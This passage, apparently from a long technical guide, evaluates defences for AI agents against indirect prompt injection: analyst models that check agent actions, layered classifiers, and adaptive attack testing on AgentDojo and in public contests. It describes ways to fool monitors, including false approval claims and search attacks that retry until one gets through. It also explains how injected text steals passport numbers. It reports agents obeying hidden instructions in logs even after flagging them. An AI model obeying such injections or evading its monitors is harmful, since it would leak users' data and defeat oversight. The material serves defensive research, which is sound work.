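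| IntentGuard | The agent's entire context | The software hides the suspicious text and runs the agent again, or asks the user |

The Critic is a separate model, built with Gemini, that runs after the agent has planned each action. Parker argues that a web page cannot poison the Critic directly, because it never reads unfiltered web content. But if the manager asks her agent to pay the invoice in a supplier's latest e-mail, an analyst like this sees a payment to an account number and cannot determine whether the number belongs to the supplier or the attacker.

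More context does not necessarily solve that problem. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) describes a defence that removes instructions from a suspicious tool output, reruns the agent, and checks whether it still proposes the same action. The team designed 36 attacks specifically against this mechanism. Of the 19 that worked on the undefended agent, the defence stopped 17. The other two supplied a false recipient as an ordinary-looking fact, so there was no instruction to remove. Catching a false account number requires an independent record, such as the company's own list of supplier accounts.

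AlignmentCheck has slightly more information than the Critic because agents often state their reasons. An agent may write that it is transferring money because a website told it to, which reveals the attack. However, AlignmentCheck cannot verify such statements without the tool outputs. If the manager asked the agent to follow a colleague's checklist, AlignmentCheck would have only the agent's account of the checklist's contents.

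Task Shield reads the checklist too. It uses a language model to extract every instruction from each message, including implicit and nested ones. Instructions in the user's messages become the list of user tasks *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on. For each instruction *e* found in the agent's plans, tool calls or tool outputs, the model gives a score *c*(*e*, *t*ⱼ) between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to each user task, and the software adds up the scores:

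*C*(*e*) = Σⱼ *c*(*e*, *t*ⱼ)

It flags the instruction if the total is zero. Checking which meeting rooms are free scores high when the user wants to book one, because it is a necessary step. Searching recent files for a budget the user wants to share gets a medium score, because it is a reasonable attempt. Forwarding the quarterly report should score zero against the question about invoices.

A threshold of zero is lenient, because an instruction passes if it has even a slight connection to any user task. A long conversation with many tasks also gives an attacker more chances to find a connection. The benefit of this leniency is that Task Shield can accept the items on a to-do list the user has asked the agent to complete, though this doesn't establish that every item is legitimate.

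IntentGuard doesn't compare the action with the user's goal at all. It finds out which text the agent intends to obey and checks where that text came from:

1. *List the instructions.* The software begins the agent's reasoning with words that lead the model to repeat every instruction it is about to follow. When the model tries to finish reasoning, the software makes it revise the list. IntentGuard uses the instructions from both lists.

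2. *Trace each one.* The software compares the words of each listed instruction with successive stretches of the context and finds the ones that largely match.

3. *Act on the source.* If an instruction came from a tool output, the software hides that passage and runs the agent again, or asks the user to confirm.

This approach could stop an agent from marking a message as read on an attacker's orders, even though the action suits the task, because the order came from an e-mail. For the same reason, it would stop the agent from following the colleague's checklist. Kang and colleagues accept this and argue that the only secure remedy is for the user to mark such a document as trusted.

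### Measured results

Parker's post contains no test results for the Critic. The table gives the main results for the other designs.

| Design and type of attack | Agent | Attack success, before and after | Benign utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck, static, AgentDojo | Recorded runs of ten models | 17.6% → 2.9% | 47.7% → 43.1% |
| Task Shield, static, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 47.7% → 2.1% | 69.1% → 73.2% |
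| IntentGuard, adaptive, AgentDojo | Qwen3-32B | 72.3% → 9.2% | 77.3% → 77.3% |
| IntentGuard, adaptive, Mind2Web | Qwen3-32B | 100% → 8.5% | 84.0% → 81.0% |
| IntentGuard, adaptive, Mind2Web | GPT-OSS-20B | 72.6% → 10.9% | 74.0% → 74.5% |

The rows can't be used to rank the designs, because the agents and attacks differ. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on records of old runs, so it never intervened in a live one. They counted an attack as stopped if AlignmentCheck flagged any step, and counted a successful clean run as a failure if it was flagged. The drop in the success rate on clean runs from 47.7% to 43.1% therefore means that AlignmentCheck would have stopped about one in ten successful clean runs. On Meta's own benchmark of 300 clean and 300 attacked scenarios, its false-positive rate was only 2.5%, and it detected over 83% of the attacks.

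Those figures are for Llama 4 Maverick, a large model. Smaller analysts also blocked most attacks on AgentDojo, but models such as Llama 3.1 8B blocked so much legitimate work that the agent became much less useful. This fits the shopping trace, in which the smallest model flagged the user's own task as the violation.

Task Shield performed very well in its creators' tests. It raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%, since the agent gets a warning and can continue. Zhang and colleagues obtained weaker results when they tested it as a competitor to AgentSentry. Against the same type of attack on GPT-4o, they measured an attack success rate of 4.2% and utility under attack of 54.1%. Task Shield also intervened wrongly on 22 of 97 clean tasks, and on 10 and 12 with two other models. Researchers testing a rival method have less reason to tune it well, and their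 undefended GPT-4o also behaved differently, so the true figures may lie between the two sets. Both teams found that Task Shield stops most static attacks, but how much it disrupts ordinary work is uncertain.

IntentGuard's results are the most informative about determined attackers because the attacks were adaptive: a language model repeatedly rewrote each injection and could take the agent's reasoning into account. Kang and colleagues expected such attacks to be difficult, since text that persuades a model to hide an instruction is itself an instruction, which the model should also list. Making the model list its instructions twice also helped. In the AgentDojo test, the attacks succeeded about 30% of the time with only the first list, less than 20% with only the revised list, and under 10% with both.

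The lists are still far from complete. Kang and colleagues compared them with what the agent did in the same test. The agent carried out 30.2% of all the instructions it was given. Instructions that it carried out but that weren't on a list made up 10.9% of the total, so the lists missed more than a third of the instructions it obeyed. That figure mixes the user's instructions with the attacker's, so it isn't the rate of missed attacks, but it shows that a model's account of its intentions is unreliable. IntentGuard raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

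The response to an alert affects utility as much as the detection does. When AgentSentry detects an attack, it cleans the contaminated text, revises the agent's action and lets the agent continue. In one set of 560 attacked runs, the agent completed 92.3% of its users' tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version with the same detection that ended the run at each alert. No attack succeeded in either version, but the completion rate fell to 55.4% when alerts ended the run.

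### How an attacker can hijack the analyst

An attacker can manipulate an analyst that reads tool outputs just as he can manipulate the agent, for example by claiming that the user has already approved a transfer. In Task Shield, he can try to keep his instruction out of the list of extracted instructions, or persuade the model to score it above zero. He cannot simply add a task to the user's list, because Task Shield builds that list only from user messages. Jia and colleagues name adaptive attacks as a vulnerability, and they tested only static ones.

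Even without tool outputs, the analyst can still be exposed to the attacker's words, because the agent may quote an e-mail in its reasoning or copy a sentence from it into a message. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that an injection could manipulate both the agent and AlignmentCheck. They withhold tool outputs for this reason and suggest screening AlignmentCheck's input with PromptGuard. This should help against familiar override phrases, but much less against a false statement that the user has changed her request.

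Metadata gives an attacker less room to persuade the Critic. He may be able to choose an address or link that the agent passes along, but it is hard to fit an argument into one. A hijacked agent could instead use the Critic's feedback to find an action that passes. Chrome lets the agent revise its plan after a veto, which helps when the agent has made an honest mistake but also gives a hijacked agent another attempt. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user. Developers of similar systems could make this handover compulsory after a small number of vetoes.

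The user's request must also reach the analyst without passing through the agent. If the agent summarises the request, an attacker who controls the agent can change the standard by which the analyst judges the agent's actions. The software should copy the user's original words directly to the analyst.

### What specialised training adds

The analysts above are general models with security instructions. Chennabasappa and colleagues used no extra training for AlignmentCheck and argue that judging whether an action fits a goal does not usually require specialist knowledge. That seems right for the finance manager's case, where the analyst has to judge what her question about invoices requires.

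A safety model that reasons over a written policy also works from instructions, but its developers train it to apply whatever rules it receives. The manager's company could add a rule against sending financial reports outside the company without her confirmation. The analyst could then stop the forwarding even if her request were vague enough to seem to permit it, and the company could change the rule without retraining the model. AlignmentCheck's prompt already resembles a short policy, so the advantage of a specially trained model would be that it follows long or complicated rules more consistently. None of the tests above included such a model.

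Other developers train models further on security material. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) introduces Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on a curated collection of cybersecurity texts. The model matches the much larger Llama 3.1-70B on some security tasks. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), a later version that reasons before answering scored 75.3% on matching software vulnerabilities to their underlying causes, compared with 68.4% for Llama-3.3-70B and 71.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. On multiple-choice questions about security threats, the later version was level with Llama-3.3-70B and about two points behind GPT-OSS-120B.

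Such knowledge should help when an agent wants to run a shell command or install a software package, since the analyst has to understand what the command would do, but it is of little use for deciding whether a report answers a question about invoices. The benchmarks also do not measure whether the model obeys instructions in the material it analyses. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes competitive scores for the chat version on general instruction-following, which is useful in an assistant but is also what injection exploits. The model's size is a further concern, because Foundation-Sec-8B has the same size and architecture as Llama 3.1 8B, which made a poor analyst in Meta's tests because it blocked too much. Security training might correct this, but higher scores on knowledge tests do not establish that it does.

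A model that reads server logs or reported e-mails for a security team can't be isolated from attackers' text, because that text is the evidence it has to examine. There is little published evidence on how well security-trained models resist injections in such material. Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, a personal blog post, describes an informal trial with eight log entries that contained hidden instructions. The chat version of Foundation-Sec obeyed all eight, and the reasoning version obeyed between five and seven, depending on the run. The reasoning version correctly identified an instruction to suppress alerts in one entry, then classified the entry as harmless. Eight texts by one writer can't establish a failure rate, but the trial gives developers a good reason to test a security model on logs containing injections before relying on it.

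### When several layers miss the same attacks

Developers often combine the defences in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. Suppose an agent obeys 5% of injections, a screening classifier misses 20%, and an analyst misses 10%. If their errors are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Out of 10,000 injections, the agent would obey 500 if it had no other protection. The classifier would miss 100 of those 500, and the analyst would miss 10 of those 100.

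Now suppose the separate miss rates stay the same but the errors overlap completely, so that both the classifier and the analyst miss all 500 attacks that the agent obeys. This is possible because the classifier misses 2,000 attacks in total and the analyst misses 1,000. All 500 attacks then succeed, which is 5%, the same as without the extra layers.

The general formula uses conditional probabilities:

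P(success) = P(agent obeys) × P(classifier misses, given that the agent obeys) × P(analyst misses, given both)

The developer therefore needs to know how often the classifier misses the attacks that defeat this agent, and how often the analyst misses those that also get past the classifier. If these rates are 60% and 50%, 1.5% of injections succeed, which is 15 times the rate if the failures were independent.

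Meta's results give a rough measure of how often PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck miss the same attacks. In the recorded AgentDojo runs, 17.63% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 7.53% with PromptGuard alone and 2.89% with AlignmentCheck alone. With both in place, the rate would have been 1.23% if their errors were independent (17.63% × (7.53 / 17.63) × (2.89 / 17.63)) and 2.89% if they overlapped completely. The measured rate was 1.75%, about a third of the way from independence to complete overlap. PromptGuard missed 43% of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, but 61% of those that AlignmentCheck also missed.

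False alarms also add up when the two defences are combined. PromptGuard alone lowered benign utility by 0.7 percentage points, AlignmentCheck alone by 4.6, and both together by 5.1, close to the sum. AlignmentCheck provided most of the protection in this test. Adding PromptGuard prevented a further 1.1% of attacks and lowered utility by another 0.4 points.

A shared base model is one likely cause of overlap. Two copies of a model have learned the same associations, so a text that works on the agent may also work on an analyst built from the same weights. Task Shield used the same model as the agent in its tests, and Chrome's agent and its Critic are both Gemini models. Kang and colleagues also used the agent's own model as the detector when they tested PromptArmor, which prompts a language model to find injections in text. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-32B, PromptArmor cut the success rate of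 template attacks from 46.8% to 25.9%, but that of adaptive attacks only from 72.3% to 65.9%. The shared model may have made the attacker's work easier, but the experiment did not compare it with a detector built on a different model.

Using another developer's model for the analyst should reduce this overlap, since attacks trained against one model often fail on others. Isolating the analyst should also help, because a persuasive text cannot affect a model that never reads it. IntentGuard can use neither measure, because only the agent's own model, reading the same context, can list what the agent intends to do.

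Detectors built on different base models can still make some of the same errors. In Meta's test, AlignmentCheck ran on Llama 4 Maverick, which has little in common with PromptGuard, yet the two detectors' errors still overlapped somewhat. Some attacks are probably hard for any detector because the text reads like ordinary business and the action fits the task. An adaptive attacker will look for those attacks, so tests with static attacks probably underestimate the overlap.

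### Delay and computation

PromptGuard takes about 0.09 seconds to classify a passage on a data-centre processor. In the published trace with Dora's website, AlignmentCheck took 0.86 seconds for the first action and 1.49 for the second. At that pace, checking ten actions would add about 9 to 15 seconds, and later checks may take longer because the analyst has more steps to read. Task Shield needs model calls to extract and score the instructions in each message. Jia and colleagues say the cost of these calls limited their evaluation to one benchmark and one family of models.

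IntentGuard adds less delay than AgentSentry because the agent lists its instructions in the same pass that produces its answer, and tracing them takes less than 0.1 seconds. AgentSentry has to rerun the agent. With Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry raised the average time for a clean task from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds, and for an attacked task from 26.4 to 50.1 seconds.

Developers can reduce this delay. Chrome runs its injection classifier while the agent is planning, but the Critic has to wait for the finished plan. Meta is exploring a smaller model trained to imitate the large analyst, as well as checks that run only when the stakes are high. With such selective checks, the manager's agent could search the inbox and open messages without delay, and wait for the analyst only before sending something.

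However, checking only the last step can miss attacks. An attacker can make the agent read extra private files before it sends an authorised e-mail to the authorised recipient, so that the files' contents end up in the message. Zhang and colleagues tested 48 long tasks with attacks of this kind. Seven attacks succeeded against AgentSentry, which tracks how the agent's behaviour changes over several steps, and 43 succeeded when they switched that tracking off. An analyst that runs only before a message leaves should therefore also receive a list of the files the agent has read and check whether the user's request required them.

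## Testing the defence against attackers who adapt

The developer now has a trained agent, a classifier and an analyst model. Most of the results so far come from static attacks, but a real attacker can keep changing the text until something gets through, so the developer needs to test the whole system against attackers who adapt.

### The order of the test

1. *Fix what the attacker knows.* Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access. With the most access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. With less, he sees the scores the model gives to possible outputs, and with the least, he sees only what it writes. The developer also has to decide whether the attacker has read a description of the defence. Security engineers normally assume that he has.

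2. *Fix the number of attempts.* An attack success rate after one attempt and a rate after 800 are different quantities, so the developer should choose the limit before seeing any results.

3. *Choose the tasks.* Neither the users' tasks nor the attacker's should have appeared in training. The agent should also be capable of each attacker's task. If it can't forward a report when the finance manager asks, its failure to forward one for an attacker is no evidence of resistance. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how the AgentDojo benchmark checks this by giving the agent the attacker's task as if it came from the user.

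4. *Run static attacks, then adaptive ones, on the same cases.* Static attacks are cheap and quickly expose gross failures. Both kinds should face the complete system, with the classifier and analyst switched on, because a text that persuades the agent may still trigger the classifier.

5. *Report all three rates.* These are the attack success rate, utility under attack and benign utility, together with the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts.

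Knowing how a defence works can make an attack more likely to succeed. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for matching tool calls. Nasr and colleagues attacked it on Llama-3.3-70B and succeeded in 76% of cases without using any knowledge of how it works. An attacker who had read the MELON paper succeeded in 95% of cases by writing texts that had different effects in the two runs.

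### How AgentDojo scores a run

Most of the agent results above come from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built from four simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has a state, such as the contents of an inbox or the balance of an account, which the agent's tools can read and change. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's tasks. Pairing every user task with every attacker's task in the same environment gives

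(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 cases

and later versions have over 900.

For each case, the software puts the attack into a marked slot inside ordinary content, such as the body of an e-mail. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to solve it, so researchers can choose slots that the agent will read. After the run, two short programs check the result. The *utility function* uses the agent's answer and the state of the simulated environment before and after the run to check whether the agent did what the user asked. The *security function* checks whether the attacker got what he wanted. In the finance manager's case, the utility function would check the answer for the correct due dates, and the security function would check the simulated outbox for a report sent to the attacker's address.

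Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed programs to judge each run because an attack that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model acting as judge. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which compares 13 models on AgentDojo, uses the record of tool calls as well as the final state to determine whether an attack succeeded. The record matters when a harmful action changes nothing in the environment, for example when an agent leaks a password by opening a web address that contains it.

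A fixed program for scoring attacks detects only the outcome its author specified, so it would probably count an agent as having resisted if the agent obeyed the attacker but forwarded the wrong report. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo, the automatic scoring sometimes failed, and human judges had to decide the appeals.

Two of AgentDojo's definitions also affect comparisons between papers. AgentDojo counts a run towards utility under attack only if the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects, which is stricter than the definition used here. It also sometimes combines several attacks and counts a case as broken if any of them succeeds. If three attacks each break 10 cases out of 100, and no two attacks break the same case, each attack's success rate is 10% but the combined rate is 30%. The combined rate is closer to what an attacker who tries all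 three would achieve.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of these had near-zero attack success rates in their creators' own tests. Each automated attack repeatedly generates texts, scores them against the defended system and uses the best to write new ones.

The tests used three kinds of automated attack. The gradient-based attack, used on only one defence, calculated which changes to the text would help most. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model read the paper describing the defence, then improved its texts over 32 sessions of five rounds for each case. The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier texts, eight at a time, while another model scored how close each came to success. This attack had up to 800 attempts on each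 of 80 AgentDojo cases.

| Family | Defence | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
| Prompting | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Screening | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Screening | PIGuard | 71% |
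| Secret knowledge | DataSentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 95% |

Spotlighting marks parts of the prompt so the model can tell trusted text from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. A "secret knowledge" defence relies on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, such as DataSentinel's secret phrase. The rates are not a reliable ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them with different benchmarks and attacks.

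The search attack allows a fairer comparison because the researchers ran it on the same AgentDojo cases with several defences and models. The static attack below is a standard AgentDojo template, and benign utility is measured over all 97 user tasks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Search | Benign utility | GPT-5 Mini: static | Search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74.2% | 0% | 75% | 72.2% |
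| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75.3% | 0% | 47% | 76.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73.2% | 0% | 69% | 75.3% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72.2% | 0% | 75% | 77.3% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39.2% | 0% | 49% | 53.6% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 58.8% | 0% | 56% | 60.8% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 57.7% | 0% | 71% | 66.0% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search succeeded in three quarters of cases. A developer who relied on the static attack alone would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON both stopped the static attack completely but failed in most cases against the search.

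On Gemini, PIGuard resisted the search best but cut the number of completed user tasks from 72 to 38. On the same benchmark with Qwen3-4B, He et al. had found no measurable loss from PIGuard. The reason for the difference is unclear, and a developer can't assume that either result will hold for another agent.

Some tests also combined layers of defence. Against the Meta SecAlign model, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injection, the search succeeded in 96% of cases. Adding PromptGuard lowered this only to 95%, while MELON lowered it to 84% and PIGuard to 64%. Layers can therefore help against adaptive attacks, but PIGuard, which added the most protection, again roughly halved the agent's benign utility, from 73.2% to 38.1%.

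### What a 95% success rate means

A search success rate of 95% means that the program found at least one working text in 95% of cases, not that 95% of its texts worked. The program also received feedback that few real attackers would get, such as a classifier's confidence score after each attempt to fool it. An attacker who e-mails the finance manager cannot see how her agent scored his last message.

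He may not need to, though. If her company uses a commercial product, he can buy the same one, practise on his own account, and send her only the finished text. This may not take long. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts.

Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, because an automated attacker may learn to exploit the scoring. In one case, their attacking model repeated a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. This raised the score without showing anything useful about the defence.

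None of the 12 defences was an analyst model that compares the agent's actions with the user's request. The researchers also left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the design of those systems prevents most of the chosen attacks from succeeding. The researchers' results are therefore direct evidence against the prompts, training methods and detectors they tested, but only a reason for caution about analyst models. The best evidence on how analyst models withstand adaptive attacks still comes from IntentGuard's creators, who measured attack success rates of about 10% against it.

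### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants, who wrote injections for 40 challenges. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but did not know whether a defence was present. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search program. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios alone. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse. Much of the group's advantage probably came from many people starting with different ideas, and Nasr and colleagues expect that running the search several times would also improve its result.

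The success rate per submission was much lower, often only a few per cent, and it is a poor way to compare defences. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard, although PromptGuard is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. Each challenge used only one pair of tasks, and participants differed in skill and effort, so differences this large can arise even if the defence has no effect.

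Nasr and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds a defence first try to break it by hand. They also want companies to tell their human testers how the defence works.

### The gap between static and adaptive attacks on a small model

In their June 2026 paper on task alignment, He and colleagues tested seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B against five static and six adaptive attacks. Averaged over the seven defences, the most successful static attack on each had a success rate of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack had a success rate of 41.8%. They also tested their own defence, RETA, which trains the agent to check that each planned tool call follows from the user's task.

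| Defence | Highest static rate, 420 cases | Highest adaptive rate, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% |

The gap between the columns exaggerates the effect of adaptation. To save computing time, He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, all chosen because simple static attacks had already beaten the undefended model on them. Some of the rise therefore comes from using cases that are harder to defend. Running the static attacks separately on those 40 cases would have shown how much of the rise this explains.

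Comparing defences within the right-hand column avoids this problem. On the same 40 cases, the strongest attack beat the undefended agent 23 times and the agent with PIGuard 20 times, so PIGuard gave almost no protection. MELON reduced the number of successful attacks to 12, and Meta SecAlign reduced it to 10.

These rates are far below those Nasr and colleagues reported, which were 89% for MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 96% for Meta SecAlign. The genetic search, the strongest attack in the table, had only 200 attempts per case, a quarter of the number Nasr and colleagues allowed. The agents also differed, and a 4-billion-parameter model may attempt an attacker's task and fail. Both sets of results show that adaptive attacks break defences that look strong in static tests, but they do not establish a single rate for either defence.

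RETA had the lowest average attack success rate, 2.9% over the six adaptive attacks. It also had the lowest average utility under attack, at 55.8%, compared with 57.5% for the undefended agent and 69.2% for Meta SecAlign. He et al. found that the agent sometimes rejected information it needed because it came from an outside source. In other failed runs, the agent correctly identified the attacker's instruction as untrusted in its reasoning but carried it out anyway. A test of the reasoning alone would have counted those runs as successes for the defence.

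The four people who wrote this paper also wrote *PIPETTE*, and both papers train agents on AgentDyn and test them on AgentDojo, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Some baseline results also differ between the papers. Meta SecAlign reduced the number of clean tasks Llama-3.1-8B completed, out of 97, by two in the RETA tests but by ten in the *PIPETTE* tests.

### A public competition on 13 models

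The 2026 competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe used larger commercial models and much more human effort. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with government institutes in Britain and the United States and several of the companies whose models it tested. The prizes totalled $40,000. In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used ordinary tools, in 15 it wrote software, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots.

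Participants saw the models under random names, so a model's reputation could not influence which ones they attacked. A program checked for the harmful tool call in most scenarios, and a second judge scored whether the agent's final reply concealed the attack. Participants could try a text and read the agent's response as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. The success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% given earlier count every attempt, including those never submitted.

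The gap between models is different when measured by the number of scenarios in which each model failed at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results, after about 12,000 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37, after about 19,600 attempts. A model that fails in 0.5% of attempts can therefore still fail at least once in about a third of the scenarios.

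Attacks succeeded most often with ordinary tools, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a test of difficult science questions was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task correctly. Dziemian and colleagues think robustness now depends more on how each company trains its models.

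They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Attacks collected from a robust model should therefore give developers a harder static test than attacks collected from a weak one. The more robust Claude and GPT models failed again in at least half of the reruns of attacks that had beaten them. An attacker who practises on his own account therefore has a good chance of his finished text working the first time he sends it.

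Of the rerun attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the original competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests an improvement, but nobody had adapted an attack to Gemini 3 Pro, while some of the attacks had been written specifically for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The competition was also narrower than a real deployment. The attacker controlled one piece of text, and the agent had one turn to respond, though it could make several tool calls. Most models ran with extended reasoning switched off. The same models could therefore have different rates in ordinary use.

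Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own safety results in system cards, which are documents released with new models. The injection rates in these cards may not be comparable with the rates above, because a rate can be for one attempt or for the best of many, and the test can cover the model alone or the product with its classifiers and confirmation steps switched on. A low rate for a protected product is useful to people who use that product, but a company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get the same protection.

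### From one attempt to many

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. So when a developer reports a 1% attack success rate, a patient attacker might still usually beat the system within a day.

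The calculation assumes that every case is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose attacks on 10 of 100 cases succeed 10% of the time and attacks on the other 90 never succeed. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each case, the attacker has broken almost exactly 10 cases, not 63.

The competition results suggest that some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others. Claude Opus 4.5 faced 12,000 attempts, an average of about 324 for each of its 37 scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios, or roughly 30. They succeeded in 13. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the shortfall.

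The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who revises his text after each failure may raise his chance of success. In the competition, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. It grew faster in a few periods, possibly because participants had discovered a strategy that worked widely. They had not run out of working attacks when the competition ended.

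A developer can measure the share of cases broken after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts instead of relying on the formula. If the share is still rising at the last point, the test allowed too few attempts to show how much a more persistent attacker could achieve. The developer can then compare these numbers of attempts with how many the product would realistically allow before blocking a sender.

### How much 40 tasks can establish

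Adaptive tests take a lot of resources, so researchers often use few tasks, and chance can then account for large differences in results. When He and colleagues compared attack collections for *PIPETTE*, attackers hijacked one version of Qwen3-4B on 19 of 40 tasks and the other on 11.

For a measured rate *p* on *n* tasks, a standard 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

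where *z* is 1.96. It gives roughly 33% to 63% for the first version and 16% to 43% for the second. The intervals overlap between 33% and 43%, but this does not establish that the versions are equally robust. It shows mainly that 40 tasks leave each rate very uncertain. Halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many tasks.

The intervals also don't account for both versions being tested on the same tasks. Some tasks are easier to attack than others, which affects both versions alike. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by using only the tasks where the two versions had different outcomes.

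Suppose first that the 11 tasks on which the stronger version failed were all among the 19 on which the weaker one failed. The versions would then differ on eight tasks, with the weaker one losing every time. If they were really equally robust, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all eight falling the same way would be

2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.8%

That would be strong evidence of a real difference. But if the two versions failed on entirely different tasks, they would differ on 30 tasks, 19 in one direction and 11 in the other. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about 20% of the time. Because the same totals can support different conclusions, researchers should publish the outcome of every task so that others can make the comparison.

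Each total is the highest from three attacks, and the strongest attack may have differed between the two versions. A fair paired test would compare the versions under one attack at a time, or count a task as a failure if any of the three attacks succeeded. Taking the highest of several uncertain rates also tends to overstate the rate for each version.

Even a paired test accounts only for chance differences between tasks. Retraining the same model on the same attacks in a different random order could produce a stronger or weaker agent. To find out which attack collection is better, and not just which of two trained agents is, a developer would need to train several agents on each collection and compare the groups.

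## How well the defences resist data theft

Most of the attack success rates above mix several kinds of harm, such as sending money, deleting appointments and leaking passwords. Data theft is often one of the harder attacks to carry out, because the agent has to find a particular secret, copy it correctly and send it somewhere the attacker can read it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured data theft separately in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, by attacking the company's own Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models. Google has since replaced both models, so the rates can't be used to judge its current products, but the comparisons between defences are still useful.

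### Stealing a passport number from a conversation

Each test case is an invented conversation of up to ten turns that includes a passport number, a US social security number or a password reset token. The user then asks Gemini to summarise her latest e-mail or a calendar invitation, which contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a working function call that puts the secret in an e-mail to the attacker's address or in the description of a calendar event that the attacker shares with the user. If Gemini only writes out the call as text, the attack fails.

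The attacker knows neither the secret nor the conversation, so he needs a text that works in general. Shi and colleagues write his goal as finding the text *x* that maximises

E[ *A*(*M*(*u*, *d*, *x*), *d*) ]

where *u* is the user's request, *d* is the private data, and *M*(*u*, *d*, *x*) is the model's output after it has read all three. *A* is 1 if that output contains the call with the secret in it, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over requests and secrets. The researchers developed each text on one set of conversations and tested it on 500 others. A success rate of 70% therefore means that a single text stole the secret in 70% of new conversations. In the search attacks described in the previous section, by contrast, the program could write a different text for every case.

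Three automated attacks generated the texts. The first is a version of the tree search described earlier, which needs only the model's output. Since a call either works or doesn't, the search ranks failed attempts by how many characters differ between the output and the intended call. The second, actor-critic, uses one model to write texts and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini gives to the intended call. The third, beam search, adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability.

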